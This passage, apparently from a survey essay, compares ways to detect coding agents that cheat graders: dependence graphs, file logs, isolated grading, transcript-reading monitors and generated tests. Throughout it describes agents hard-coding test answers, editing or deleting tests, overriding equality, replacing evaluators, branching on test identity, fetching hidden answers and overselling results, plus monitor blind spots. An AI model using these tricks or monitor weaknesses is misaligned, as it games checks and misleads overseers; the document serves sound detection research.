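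A log of file access cannot show changes in memory, so it would miss the always-equal object and o3's replaced evaluator. It can also attribute a change to the wrong program. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, the task was to write a program that plans movements for a two-legged robot. The submitted program rewrote the grader's model of the robot so that its parts weighed almost nothing. The agent itself wrote only its solution and a scratch file. The rewrite happened when the grader ran the solution, so even a complete log would attribute it to the grader. A language model detected the cheating by reading the submitted program and its edit history.

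Logs need protection as well. *Truthgate* (2026) compared a signed record of each session with the ordinary transcript that the test system writes. In a demonstration with eight scripted agents, a judge caught the same cheats with either record, but later alterations would be detectable only in the signed one. The program that scored the records also mistakenly counted a failing test as passed if a successful command followed it on the same line.

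Instrumenting the grader gives the most direct evidence. BenchShield records each point at which files or results pass between the agent, the grader and the score. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs, including replays of known cheats. It reached a verdict on 87.5% of the runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It certified none of the 60 cheating runs as clean and wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 honest runs as cheating. A language model given only the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time, though on a different sample of 40 runs. BenchShield's structural check takes less than two minutes and needs no language model, but the full audit costs $5 to $10 per run. The tasks must also run on a particular evaluation platform.

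BenchShield's records stop at the boundary of the test process. Seeing which function performs a comparison would require tracing inside that process. The table below shows what each method should be able to see, judging by what it records rather than by any published test:

| Tampering | Static graph | File log | Tracing inside the test process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited assertion | visible | visible | visible if the original is available for comparison |
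| Automatically loaded configuration file | visible if the tool knows the runner's loading rules | visible | visible |
| Always-equal object | visible if the tool can work out what type the solution returns | not visible | visible |
| Scoring function replaced in memory | often missed | not visible | visible if tracing starts before the solution loads |

Tracing inside the process has its own weakness, because the solution runs in the same process and could interfere with the tracer.

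### Isolation as an alternative to detection

Writes to the grader's part of the slice need no detection if the agent cannot make them. Read-only tests, which Zhong and colleagues tried in one condition, prevent edited assertions but none of the other three cases. Grading in a separate process prevents more of them. Hu and colleagues' stricter grader runs the solution in its own process, converts each answer to text and compares that text with the expected answer. An always-equal object then cannot affect the comparison, and nothing loads the planted configuration file.

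Houlamy and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks with SplitBench, which copies the agent's files into a fresh environment and runs them on the test inputs there. The outputs go to a separate program, which holds the expected answers and decides the verdict. Even if the agent's code takes over the test environment, it cannot forge a pass simply by reporting one. Language models converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks that the converting models wrote, and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is weak evidence, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only after it had rejected all of its attacks. In a separate campaign, which was a fairer test, attackers could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. They passed without solving the task in 42 of 168 completed attempts,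 none of them through a flaw in SplitBench itself.

Popular benchmarks are much more open to tampering than this. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for flaws in a benchmark and writes a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On six of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the main flaw was that the agent shared an environment with the grader or that the grader trusted output the agent could influence. On two more, the grader executed input from the agent. These figures don't measure how often agents exploit such flaws.

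Patching helped only where the design was already fairly sound. One round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but a second BenchJack run found that the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of patches brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shared environment is a design choice that code patches cannot undo. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, has since added a tool that runs submitted code with fewer privileges, though Houlamy and colleagues note that the expected answers stay in the same container.

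Isolating the grader deserves priority over detecting tampering wherever a benchmark can do it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a separate grading environment would remove 82% to 95% of the exposure they found in four categories, including leaked answers and forged scores. Making files read-only would remove only about a third of the ways agents can take control of the grader's files and settings.

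Some flows remain because they pass through the output the agent is supposed to submit. In a theorem-proving task, an agent submitted a file that switched off the proof checker's central check. The grader was isolated and rebuilt everything from scratch, but it used the submitted file and gave full marks. Of the 42 passes against SplitBench, 33 exploited weak tests and three used fake implementations. In one of those three, the task was to make a library reject unsafe header values, but the agent's code left the library unfixed and replaced the function that reported results to the grader. SplitBench also cannot grade tasks with a speed target, so it does not protect timers. In 87 of the converted tasks, the grader still accepts the original test runner's report on regression tests, which check that old features still work, so an agent could forge those results.

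Ordinary software work is harder to isolate than a benchmark. A developer who asks for a new feature usually wants the agent to update the tests too, so the tests are part of both the permitted output and the grader. Even benchmarks with isolation still use some detection. For example, sudo L7 takes the grade directly from the grader's output and checks the grader program's hash, but it also records warning signs such as altered system packages or a score file that existed before grading began.

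## The case for reading the diff and the transcript

Anyone who reads code traces its dependences, even without a graph. To recognise the check for 7 in `is_prime` as a cheat, a reader must notice that `return False` runs only when `x` is 7, that no calculation produces the answer, and that a test checks for that result. Supporters of reading think a capable language model can connect these facts from the diff or the trajectory. Unlike monitors that examine a model's internal activations, such a reader needs only the text from the session.

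### Why reading might be enough

A dependence graph of the finished code leaves out the evidence in comments and the agent's notes. In Django, the clearest sign of o3's hidden flag was a comment o3 wrote about what the test suite expected. In the Carbon library, only the agent's notes connected the new branch to the tests.

The trajectory also records the order of events. Suppose an agent writes a general `is_prime`, runs the tests, sees the one for 7 fail and then adds two lines to handle 7. That sequence is strong evidence of special-casing even before anyone analyses the code.

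*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) applies this argument to agents that run machine-learning experiments to improve a metric. An honest agent and a cheating one can get the same score, so only the trajectory can show how each agent got its score. The paper's benchmark, HackBench, numbers every command in a session, and the monitor has to identify the ones that carried out the cheat. This is harder than answering yes or no, but more useful to a person who has to check the alarm.

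Reading has also caught a cheat that structural checks missed. In one of the runs that Zheng and colleagues examined, the agent had to write a function that decides whether a model's answer to a maths problem is correct, then run a particular model and report its accuracy. The function contained memorised answers to the visible examples and searched the call stack for the expected verdict. The agent built the results file from the correct answers without running the model. BenchShield's structural checks, which follow files and permissions, found no violation because the agent wrote only to files it was allowed to write. A language model that read the submitted files and their edit history identified the cheat. However, a tool that traced dependences inside the function could have found the use of the call stack.

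### Short solutions in one file

The best results for reading come from *EvilGenie*, which uses 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. *EvilGenie* held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning that their tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. In one, many pairs of numbers are correct for a certain input, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1), so an honest agent has almost no chance of passing.

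The May 2026 version gives these results for the 145 unambiguous problems:

| Outcome | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Codex (GPT-5) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution, correct | 42.1% | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| Honest attempt, wrong | 35.2% | 21.4% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Test file deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
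| Test file edited | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. The researchers also ran newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a common setup. They found no clear trend over time across all developers, although Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable.

The study compared three detectors. One flagged solutions that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Another flagged any change to the test files. The third was a language model judge that read the problem statement and the final solution file. A person then reviewed everything any detector flagged.

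The researchers conclude that language-model judges are highly effective in unambiguous cases. On such problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes. GPT-5 missed no cheats but wrongly flagged one legitimate solution that had an adjustable parameter. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cheats.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The judges' scores cover 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of them as reward hacking. According to the rates in the table, only about four of the 12 were on unambiguous problems. The researchers only spot-checked the solutions that no detector flagged, so a cheat that escaped all three detectors would probably not count as a miss.

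Held-out tests added little. Across all three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Held-out tests also missed some cheating, because Claude Code sometimes hard-coded only a few answers and still failed visible tests. For the newer models, the researchers dropped held-out tests and used a single GPT-5 judge with the check for edited files.

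In most of the cases flagged by that check, Gemini deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the one case that counted as reward hacking, Gemini removed the script's time limit, although its solution also passed the original version.

GPT-5 did worse with the ambiguous problems included, missing two of the 12 cheats and raising three false alarms. Two of the false alarms involved code that computed the right answer, then compared it with known results to choose the number of decimal places needed to pass the tests. A search for literals shared with the tests would probably flag this code too.

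These programs are short, and each solution is in one file, so the judge's input includes nearly all the relevant code and a graph could add few connections. The researchers expect detection to be harder in large codebases.

### Changes across a repository

ImpossibleBench is a larger test whose labels don't depend on a reviewer, because an agent can pass its altered tests only by breaking the instructions. Zhong and colleagues checked this on the SWE-bench tasks by running the project's real fix and an empty change against the altered tests. They discarded any task where either passed, which left 349 tasks. They also altered 103 LiveCodeBench problems but didn't check them this way.

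*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in terminal tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on reviewers. Efroni's reason is that both human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats into four types: editing tests, overloading comparison operators (as in the always-equal object), recording extra state between calls, and special-casing. When SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, OpenAI models such as GPT-5 and o3 used each type in more than 14% of their cheats. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder again mostly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheats.

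Restricting access to the tests changes which cheats a monitor has to find. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but also lowered scores on the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. A monitor used alongside read-only tests would therefore mainly need to find cheats inside the solution, which can't be detected by looking for edits to test files.

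The monitors were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and both read the full transcript. The SWE-bench part of the experiment had 2,371 cheating transcripts and the LiveCodeBench part had 193. The monitors caught almost nine in ten cheats on LiveCodeBench, but Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% on SWE-bench and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

Opus 4 scored about 15 points higher than Sonnet 4 with the same prompt and transcripts, so the advantage came from the stronger model rather than from more evidence. This is probably the study's best argument for waiting for stronger models instead of building graphs. Both monitors date from 2025, and current models would probably catch more.

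The prompt already biased the monitor towards raising an alarm by telling it to answer "cheating" when unsure and to count every edited test as cheating. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because most of the flagged transcripts that the researchers examined from the unaltered benchmarks contained real cheating.

Dependences that cross files may explain the gap between the two benchmarks, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of other differences. The SWE-bench tasks also require changes to existing software and have less precise specifications, and agents cheat on them in different ways.

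### Judging sessions alone and side by side

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* introduced TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding sessions. Of these, 249 are honest and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, including the user messages and tool outputs. Three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%.

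The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it compared sessions in a group. These figures are not the share of cheats it caught. They are macro F1 scores. An F1 score combines two shares for one class of session, the share of the monitor's labels that are right and the share of the class that it finds. The macro score averages the F1 for cheating sessions and the F1 for honest ones. On the full benchmark, a monitor that flagged nothing would get:

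F1 for honest sessions = 2 × 0.48 × 1 / (0.48 + 1) ≈ 0.65

F1 for cheating sessions = 0

macro F1 ≈ 0.33

A score of 45% is therefore poor, and 63% is far from reliable.

Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparing sessions. When it judged sessions one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the cheats. Its score rose by 34 points when it saw ten at once, presumably because the other sessions gave it examples of ordinary work. Models also identified the kind of cheating better when a larger share of the sessions were honest, which is encouraging because most real sessions are. Reinforcement learning produces many attempts at each task, so a monitor of training runs could easily make such comparisons. A developer reviewing a single change would have less to compare it with.

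TRACE also separates syntactic cheats from semantic ones. Syntactic cheats manipulate how the evaluation works, for example by weakening an assertion or recognising a test's input. Semantic cheats meet the stated requirement but defeat its purpose, for example by padding code with comments to look well documented. Once models had flagged a session, they scored 0.6 to 0.95 at naming the right kind of cheating for syntactic cheats and 0 to 0.4 for semantic ones.

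This gap is better evidence for reading the diff and transcript than for tracing data flow. Test special-casing and edited tests are syntactic cheats, which the models did well on. Some of the hardest cases involve comments, which aren't statements and so have no dependence edges to trace. However, the scores measure how well the models named cheats they had already detected, so they don't show how many syntactic cheats the models missed.

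Using several models would not help much, because the three best agreed on 90.9% of their judgements and so tended to make the same mistakes. TRACE also can't show whether a graph would do better, because its sessions are invented conversations with no real repository, and so no full program whose dependences could be traced.

### What a diff omits

Some misses happen because the monitor never receives the evidence. A diff contains the changed lines and perhaps a few lines around them, which leaves several gaps:

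| Missing from the diff | Example | Where a monitor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code that gives a line its meaning | The old file that sets `settings.STRICT` from the environment | The repository, or a graph of it |
| Links between files | The path from `RESERVED` in one file to `is_prime` in another | A graph, or careful reading of all the files |
| Edits the agent later reverted | An abandoned change to a build cache in a theorem-proving task | The transcript |
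| Files outside the repository | The replaced download utility in the attack on Terminal-Bench | The transcript, or a log of file changes |
| What the agent read | A later fix in the project's version history | The transcript, or a log of file access |

Reading files can matter as much as changing them, but a diff shows only the changes. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for it. The agents searched the repository's history for the official fix, inspected Git's internal storage, and searched the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the source.

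Zheng and colleagues found two accepted runs of a task in which the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. In one run, the agent built a program that compared the records. In the other, it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs got the same score, and the submitted answers don't show how the agent obtained them.

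A monitor may also lack the tests. Both of GPT-5's misses as a judge in *EvilGenie* involved a problem with a faulty test, which expected the answer `3 0` for the input 27 although the problem allowed only positive integers. The solution contained special logic to produce this answer. The judge's prompt included the problem and the solution but not the test, so the logic could have looked like an honest mistake. Adding the test might have been enough to catch it, without any graph.

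The transcript fills many of the gaps, but only if the monitor reads all of it. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues labelled, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the session, after much legitimate work. A transcript omits facts available only from the host system, such as which files it mounted, which of the agent's actions took effect, how it assembled the grader's inputs and where the final score came from.

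Zheng and colleagues had a language model judge 40 sessions without those facts. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the cheats and flagged 62.5% of the honest sessions. Missing evidence alone would leave a monitor guessing, but this model did worse than guessing. The sample is small enough that the difference could be chance, but the model may also have misread the evidence it had.

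A graph of the repository would supply unchanged definitions and links between files, but not reverted edits, files elsewhere on the machine or the agent's searches. Those require a record of the session. A monitor that could open files might also find the unchanged definitions by searching for them, without a graph. The monitors in EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench could not do this because they received fixed text and returned a judgement.

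### When the monitor accepts the explanation

Other misses happen even though the evidence is in the monitor's input. In the Django case where Claude Opus 4.1 appealed to backward compatibility, the task was to replace the outdated option name `db` with `database`. Simplified, the model wrote these two versions of a line, the second after a test had failed:

```
db = options.get("database", options.get("db", name))
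db = options.get("db", options.get("database", name))
```

The first version correctly gives the new name priority, and the second reverses the order. Zhong and colleagues report that the monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted the agent's argument and noted that the code still supported both names. The transcript contained the correct version, the failed test and the reversal. The monitor's prompt included a warning that agents might use backward compatibility as an excuse.

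A dependence graph would have added little, since the two versions differ only in which option comes first. The monitor needed to compare that order with the task description, which it already had.

The TRACE researchers found similar errors in individual judgements. Monitors called a session honest because the user had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about its actions. They also dismissed some cheats as ordinary poor engineering, and a more explicit prompt did not change this. The instructions for writing the sessions required that careful analysis could detect each cheat, so most misses on TRACE are probably failures of judgement.

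Real sessions also contain misleading explanations. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used language-model judges with detailed rubrics on 8,600 sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of integration tests deleted a failing test, acknowledged this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. A monitor would miss the deletion if it relied on the final summary, but would find it by reading the reasoning.

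Zhang found severe cases of overselling (misleading claims of success) in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection, and severe cases of weakening oversight without permission in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Both categories are broader than test cheating, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents tamper with graders.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of whether extra evidence improves judgement. The agent's task was to match orders with delivery records, not to write code. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. The main comparison used 60 sessions, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures.

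Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reading the full log of actions, caught 11 of the 14 attempts and wrongly flagged 3 of the 35 honest failures. Kezendirane then added a computed list of what each action had changed, such as whether a removed order belonged to the task. The list nearly revealed the answer, yet Gemini caught only 9 attempts, with one false alarm. Under a narrower definition of cheating, adding the list lowered Gemini's catches from 10 to 6. For a smaller Llama model under the same definition, it raised catches from 10 to 13 but also raised false alarms from 10 to 20.

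A third trick, which no prompt mentioned, was to raise the completed share by adding orders from outside the task and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 25 sessions that used it, with or without the added list, even though one of the prompts defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without corresponding progress. Of its 100 explanations, 82 mentioned the extra work, but Gemini did not connect that work to the score.

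The added list was not a dependence graph, and Kezendirane tested one inexpensive model with minimal reasoning, so a stronger monitor might well make the connection. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 known cheats and raised one false alarm, but it caught none of the sessions with extra orders because neither rule covered them.

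## The case for running the code on new inputs

A monitor that traces dependences or reads a transcript has to recognise the cheat, and Kezendirane's experiment showed how easily a monitor misses a trick that nobody has described to it. A monitor that runs the code on an input the agent did not prepare for needs only the right answer for that input. A program that works only for the tested cases will get such inputs wrong, whatever its data-flow graph looks like.

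Yao and colleagues give an example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of original programming tasks. The official test checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. If the first file came out too long, the agent's code cut off the end, leaving data that no program could decompress. This code fits none of the dependence patterns, because the output still depends on the input and the code neither stores an answer nor checks whether a test is running. A test that decompresses the file would expose the problem. Reading the diff might too, since the agent wrote a comment about forcing the result to be smaller.

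### Where the right answers come from

New tests are useful only if their expected answers are correct, and language models often get those wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write tests to block known bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the benchmark's own correct solution.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found the same weakness in models that review code. Each of ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40%, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones. The models could write and run their own tests, so being able to run code did not help much without reliable expected answers.

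TestJack uses the task description to decide what to test, and checks the expected results against the reference solution, a correct solution that comes with the benchmark. Without the reference, a test might have the wrong expected result. If the tests were based only on the reference, they would fail solutions that made a different but equally valid choice.

An auditing agent examines each submission that passed the official tests. It sets up three copies of the repository: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. Official tests that pass on the unpatched copy prove nothing about the submission. The agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover. It then searches the diff for likely violations, paying particular attention to code that the official tests never execute, and writes a test for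 each one it suspects. A test counts against the submission if it meets three conditions:

- It checks something the task requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The submission fails it.

A second agent compares each test with the task description and discards any that require more than the description does. Failing one of the remaining tests is enough to refute the submission.

### One in three passing solutions refuted

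TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions, or 34.4%. This lowered the resolution rate, the share of all 8,862 attempts counted as solved, from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Resolution rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
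| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refutations, so the overall rate depends heavily on that benchmark.

Most of the refuted submissions may be honest mistakes, so this is not a cheating rate. The auditor has separate labels for reward hacks, solutions that implement only the tested part of a task, and other errors, but Yao and colleagues don't report a total for each. In one case, the task was to make Navidrome, a music server, store the paths of album images in its database. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code that finds the images but never created the database column for their paths. The official test checked only that the scanner found `cover.jpg`, while TestJack's test set up a database and looked for the column. Forgetting a column is an ordinary oversight, and the failed test gives no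 evidence that the omission was deliberate.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes "unearned" passes from violations. A pass is unearned when the success is only apparent, and it is a violation only if there is also evidence that the agent deliberately exploited something that affects the grade. TestJack's 34.4% is closer to a rate of unearned passes than of violations.

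Even the number of wrong solutions is disputed. Rajan compared 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models with the reference solutions and found that 542 (40%) behaved differently on requirements stated in the instructions. Two language models both judged 47 of these to be wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all 1,344. Rajan's models and submissions differ from TestJack's, and Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. Still, 40% is close to TestJack's 43.5%, which suggests that the gap between the two studies' results comes mainly from which differences they count as errors.

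Rajan found a similar drop in training data. Of 873 patches that developers had kept for training because they passed their tests, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case the task described. A model reviewer classified 6.9% as wrong. Many of the other differences were harmless variations in ordering or formatting, but the wrong patches included clear special-casing. One skipped the exact path that a test checked, and another detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table.

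### SpecBench's visible and held-out tests

Held-out tests added little on *EvilGenie*'s short problems, but larger programs leave more room for a solution to pass the visible tests and fail elsewhere. SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, and its held-out tests combine the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out query does all three. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference:

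gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding program chose which version of the code to improve next. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

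The lookup-table compiler is the best argument for held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, Codex wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. If the search had used the held-out tests, it would have kept the real compiler.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece that could not share information with the others. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. They say this was not deliberate, so even a 65-point gap does not establish cheating.

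SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed against a different test suite under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It failed mostly by accepting invalid programs, because the suite used to develop it contained only valid ones. Nobody had optimised this compiler for SpecBench's visible tests, so its 14.5-point gap cannot come from special-casing them.

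Adding visible tests doesn't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

### What a passing run can hide

Running a solution on new inputs doesn't detect grader tampering if the solution is correct. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini removed a time limit that its program could have met, so new inputs would only have confirmed that the program worked. For this reason, the training setup in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) runs each patch in a separate environment and then has a language model read the submissions that pass. Submissions that the model classifies as successful hacks get no reward.

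Cuadron and Gupta ran into tampering while building their benchmark, which gives agents chains of 20 programming requests and runs hidden tests after each one. They had GPT-5.6 repair broken test environments and accepted a repair if the original developers' patches passed every hidden test in it. An audit later found that some environments altered test results and others had packages that behaved differently for particular hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta discarded 32 environments, all of which had passed the check because it ran inside the environment the model had modified. The final grader runs in a separate container.

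Code that branches on test identity can also pass every new test. Suppose `is_prime` does the full calculation when `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST` is set and otherwise returns a quick guess. Held-out tests that run under pytest will all pass, whatever their inputs. A script that calls the function directly, like those Rajan used to compare patches, would get the guess. TestJack might also find the guessing code, since its auditor looks for code that the official tests never execute.

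Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that no benchmark based on running tests can stop code from branching on its functional inputs, since any finite set of tests leaves some inputs untried.

They also scanned 26,355 agent sessions, containing 447,787 graded steps, with 14 families of detectors and had a sample judged. They confirmed no case in which an agent defeated the grader. This is reassuring about their grader, but the agents never saw the hidden tests and could not reach the container that ran them, so we can infer little from this about agents that can read or edit their tests.

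### Testing around the constant 7

A test generator that ignores the code would probably never find the special case in `is_prime`. If it picks 1,000 different whole numbers at random between 1 and a million, the chance that 7 is among them is 0.1%. The dependence graph shows that the return on line 3 of the patched function is control-dependent on `x == 7`, so a generator that uses the graph should try 7 and the numbers around it.

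The table shows the results for that function, for the same function with the special case deleted, and for the version that applies the special case only under pytest:

| Input | Correct answer | Patched function | Special case deleted | Pytest-only version, run directly | Pytest-only version, under pytest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True | True | True | True |
| 6 | False | False | False | False | False |
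| 7 | True | **False** | True | True | **False** |
| 8 | False | False | False | False | False |
| 9 | False | False | False | False | False |

TestJack's auditor changes a special-cased input slightly, which works when the code behind the special case is wrong. The patched function's general code handles neighbouring inputs correctly, so testing only those would find no fault. The generator also has to test 7 itself and take the expected answer from the specification, because the official test is wrong.

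Deleting the branch gives evidence even without a reference solution. Only the answer for 7 changes, out of five, and with the branch in place that answer matches the one the faulty test expects. An ordinary bug is unlikely to do that. A failed test on its own would show only that the function returns the wrong answer for 7.

For the pytest-only version, the graph also identifies the environment setting as something to vary. The answer for 7 changes with the setting, but whether a number is prime cannot depend on how the program was started, so a tester can detect the branch without knowing which answer is correct.

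The same method catches the evasion `if x % 7 == 0`, which doesn't fit the formal pattern for hard-coded answers. A generator that produces inputs satisfying this condition would try 7, 14 and 21, and the function returns the wrong answer for 7.

How far to search around each constant matters too. The answer list compares its input with 2, 3, 11 and 13. Trying every number within 2 of those constants finds one error, at 5, while trying every number within 4 finds errors at 5, 7 and 17.

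TestJack did something similar for the Open Library code that always reported one failure. One of its tests varied the number of conflicting records and expected the reported count to match, so the code failed when there were two conflicts. A second test mixed a conflicting record with one that could move, and the code wrongly left both in place.

Some special cases depend on names, which a generator can change without changing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) does this for puzzles where a model must infer a rule from labelled trains. A shortcut might state that `train0` is eastbound. Renaming the trains breaks the shortcut but not a genuine rule. In the Sphinx case, renaming `other_method` throughout the test should stop GPT-4.1's special case from working. This doesn't work for numbers, because replacing 7 with 8 changes the right answer.

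A single new input isn't always enough. A generator would have to compare two objects with `==`, then `<`, then `==` again to expose o3's hidden flag in Django. The graph can suggest that sequence because it links the two methods through the flag. Working backwards from a stored hash to a program would be impractical for the lookup-table compiler, but it would also be unnecessary because almost any new program would fail.

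TestJack's results support using the submitted code to choose tests. On three benchmarks, tests written before the auditor had seen any submission caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit refuted. Yao and colleagues then audited up to three submissions per task and reran the resulting tests on the others, which raised the figure to 72.4% at about 15% of the full audit's cost. The cheaper method also refuted many submissions that the full audit had accepted, so only about half of its refutations matched the full audit's. In both the full audit and the cheaper one, a language model read the code to choose tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing them from a dependence graph would work better.

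## Whether honest code shows the same patterns

If a tool uses the dependence graph only to choose new test inputs, a mistake wastes one test, but if it flags cheating from the graph alone, a mistake means that an agent is falsely accused. The case for treating patterns in the graph as evidence of cheating therefore depends on how often they appear in ordinary code.

### The special case for 2

Honest primality functions often try only odd divisors, which halves the work but means handling 2 separately:

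```
1  def is_prime(x):
2      if x == 2:
3          return True
4      if x < 2 or x % 2 == 0:
5          return False
6      for d in range(3, x, 2):
7          if x % d == 0:
8              return False
9      return True
```

Without lines 2 and 3, line 4 would reject 2 for being even. This special case has the same graph as the one for 7 that an agent might add to pass a wrong test:

| | Honest line | Cheating line |
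|---|---|---|
| Code | `if x == 2: return True` | `if x == 7: return False` |
| Data behind the condition | `x` | `x` |
| Data behind the returned value | none | none |
| What controls the return | the comparison | the comparison |
| Constant also in the tests | yes | yes |
| Answer correct | yes | no |

If someone corrects the ten tests so that 7 counts as prime, the honest function passes all ten. The test for 2 meets all three conditions of the hard-coding pattern, so the honest function scores 0.1, the same as the patched function on the original suite.

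Deleting the branch doesn't distinguish the two either. Without lines 2 and 3, only the answer for 2 changes, and the test fails. Deleting the branch for 7 likewise changed only the answer for 7 and made its test fail. A monitor can tell the branches apart only with information about which numbers are prime, and that information is in the specification, not the graph.

Other cheats also have honest counterparts, though the graph separates some of them:

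| Honest code | Cheat it resembles | Does the graph separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| A table of the number of days in each month | Stored answers | No. Someone has to know that the table covers every month |
| A check that a file starts with `%PDF` | A branch on a value from the tests | No. The value comes from the file format's standard |
| A `DEBUG` setting that turns on extra logging | A branch on test identity | Yes, if the setting affects only the log and not the returned value |
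| A new expected output after a requested change | An edited test | No. Someone has to read the request |
| An equality method for sums of money | The always-equal object | Yes, because the test's outcome still depends on the expected sum |

Even an object that equals everything has an honest use. Python's standard library includes one, `mock.ANY`, for tests where a particular argument doesn't matter.

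### How rare cheating changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose agents cheat in 1% of 10,000 submissions, and a monitor catches 90% of the cheats. It flags 90 of the 100 cheating submissions. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. In general, if r is the share of submissions that cheat, d the share of cheats the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate:

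share of alarms that are right = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

| False-alarm rate | Cheats flagged | Honest submissions flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

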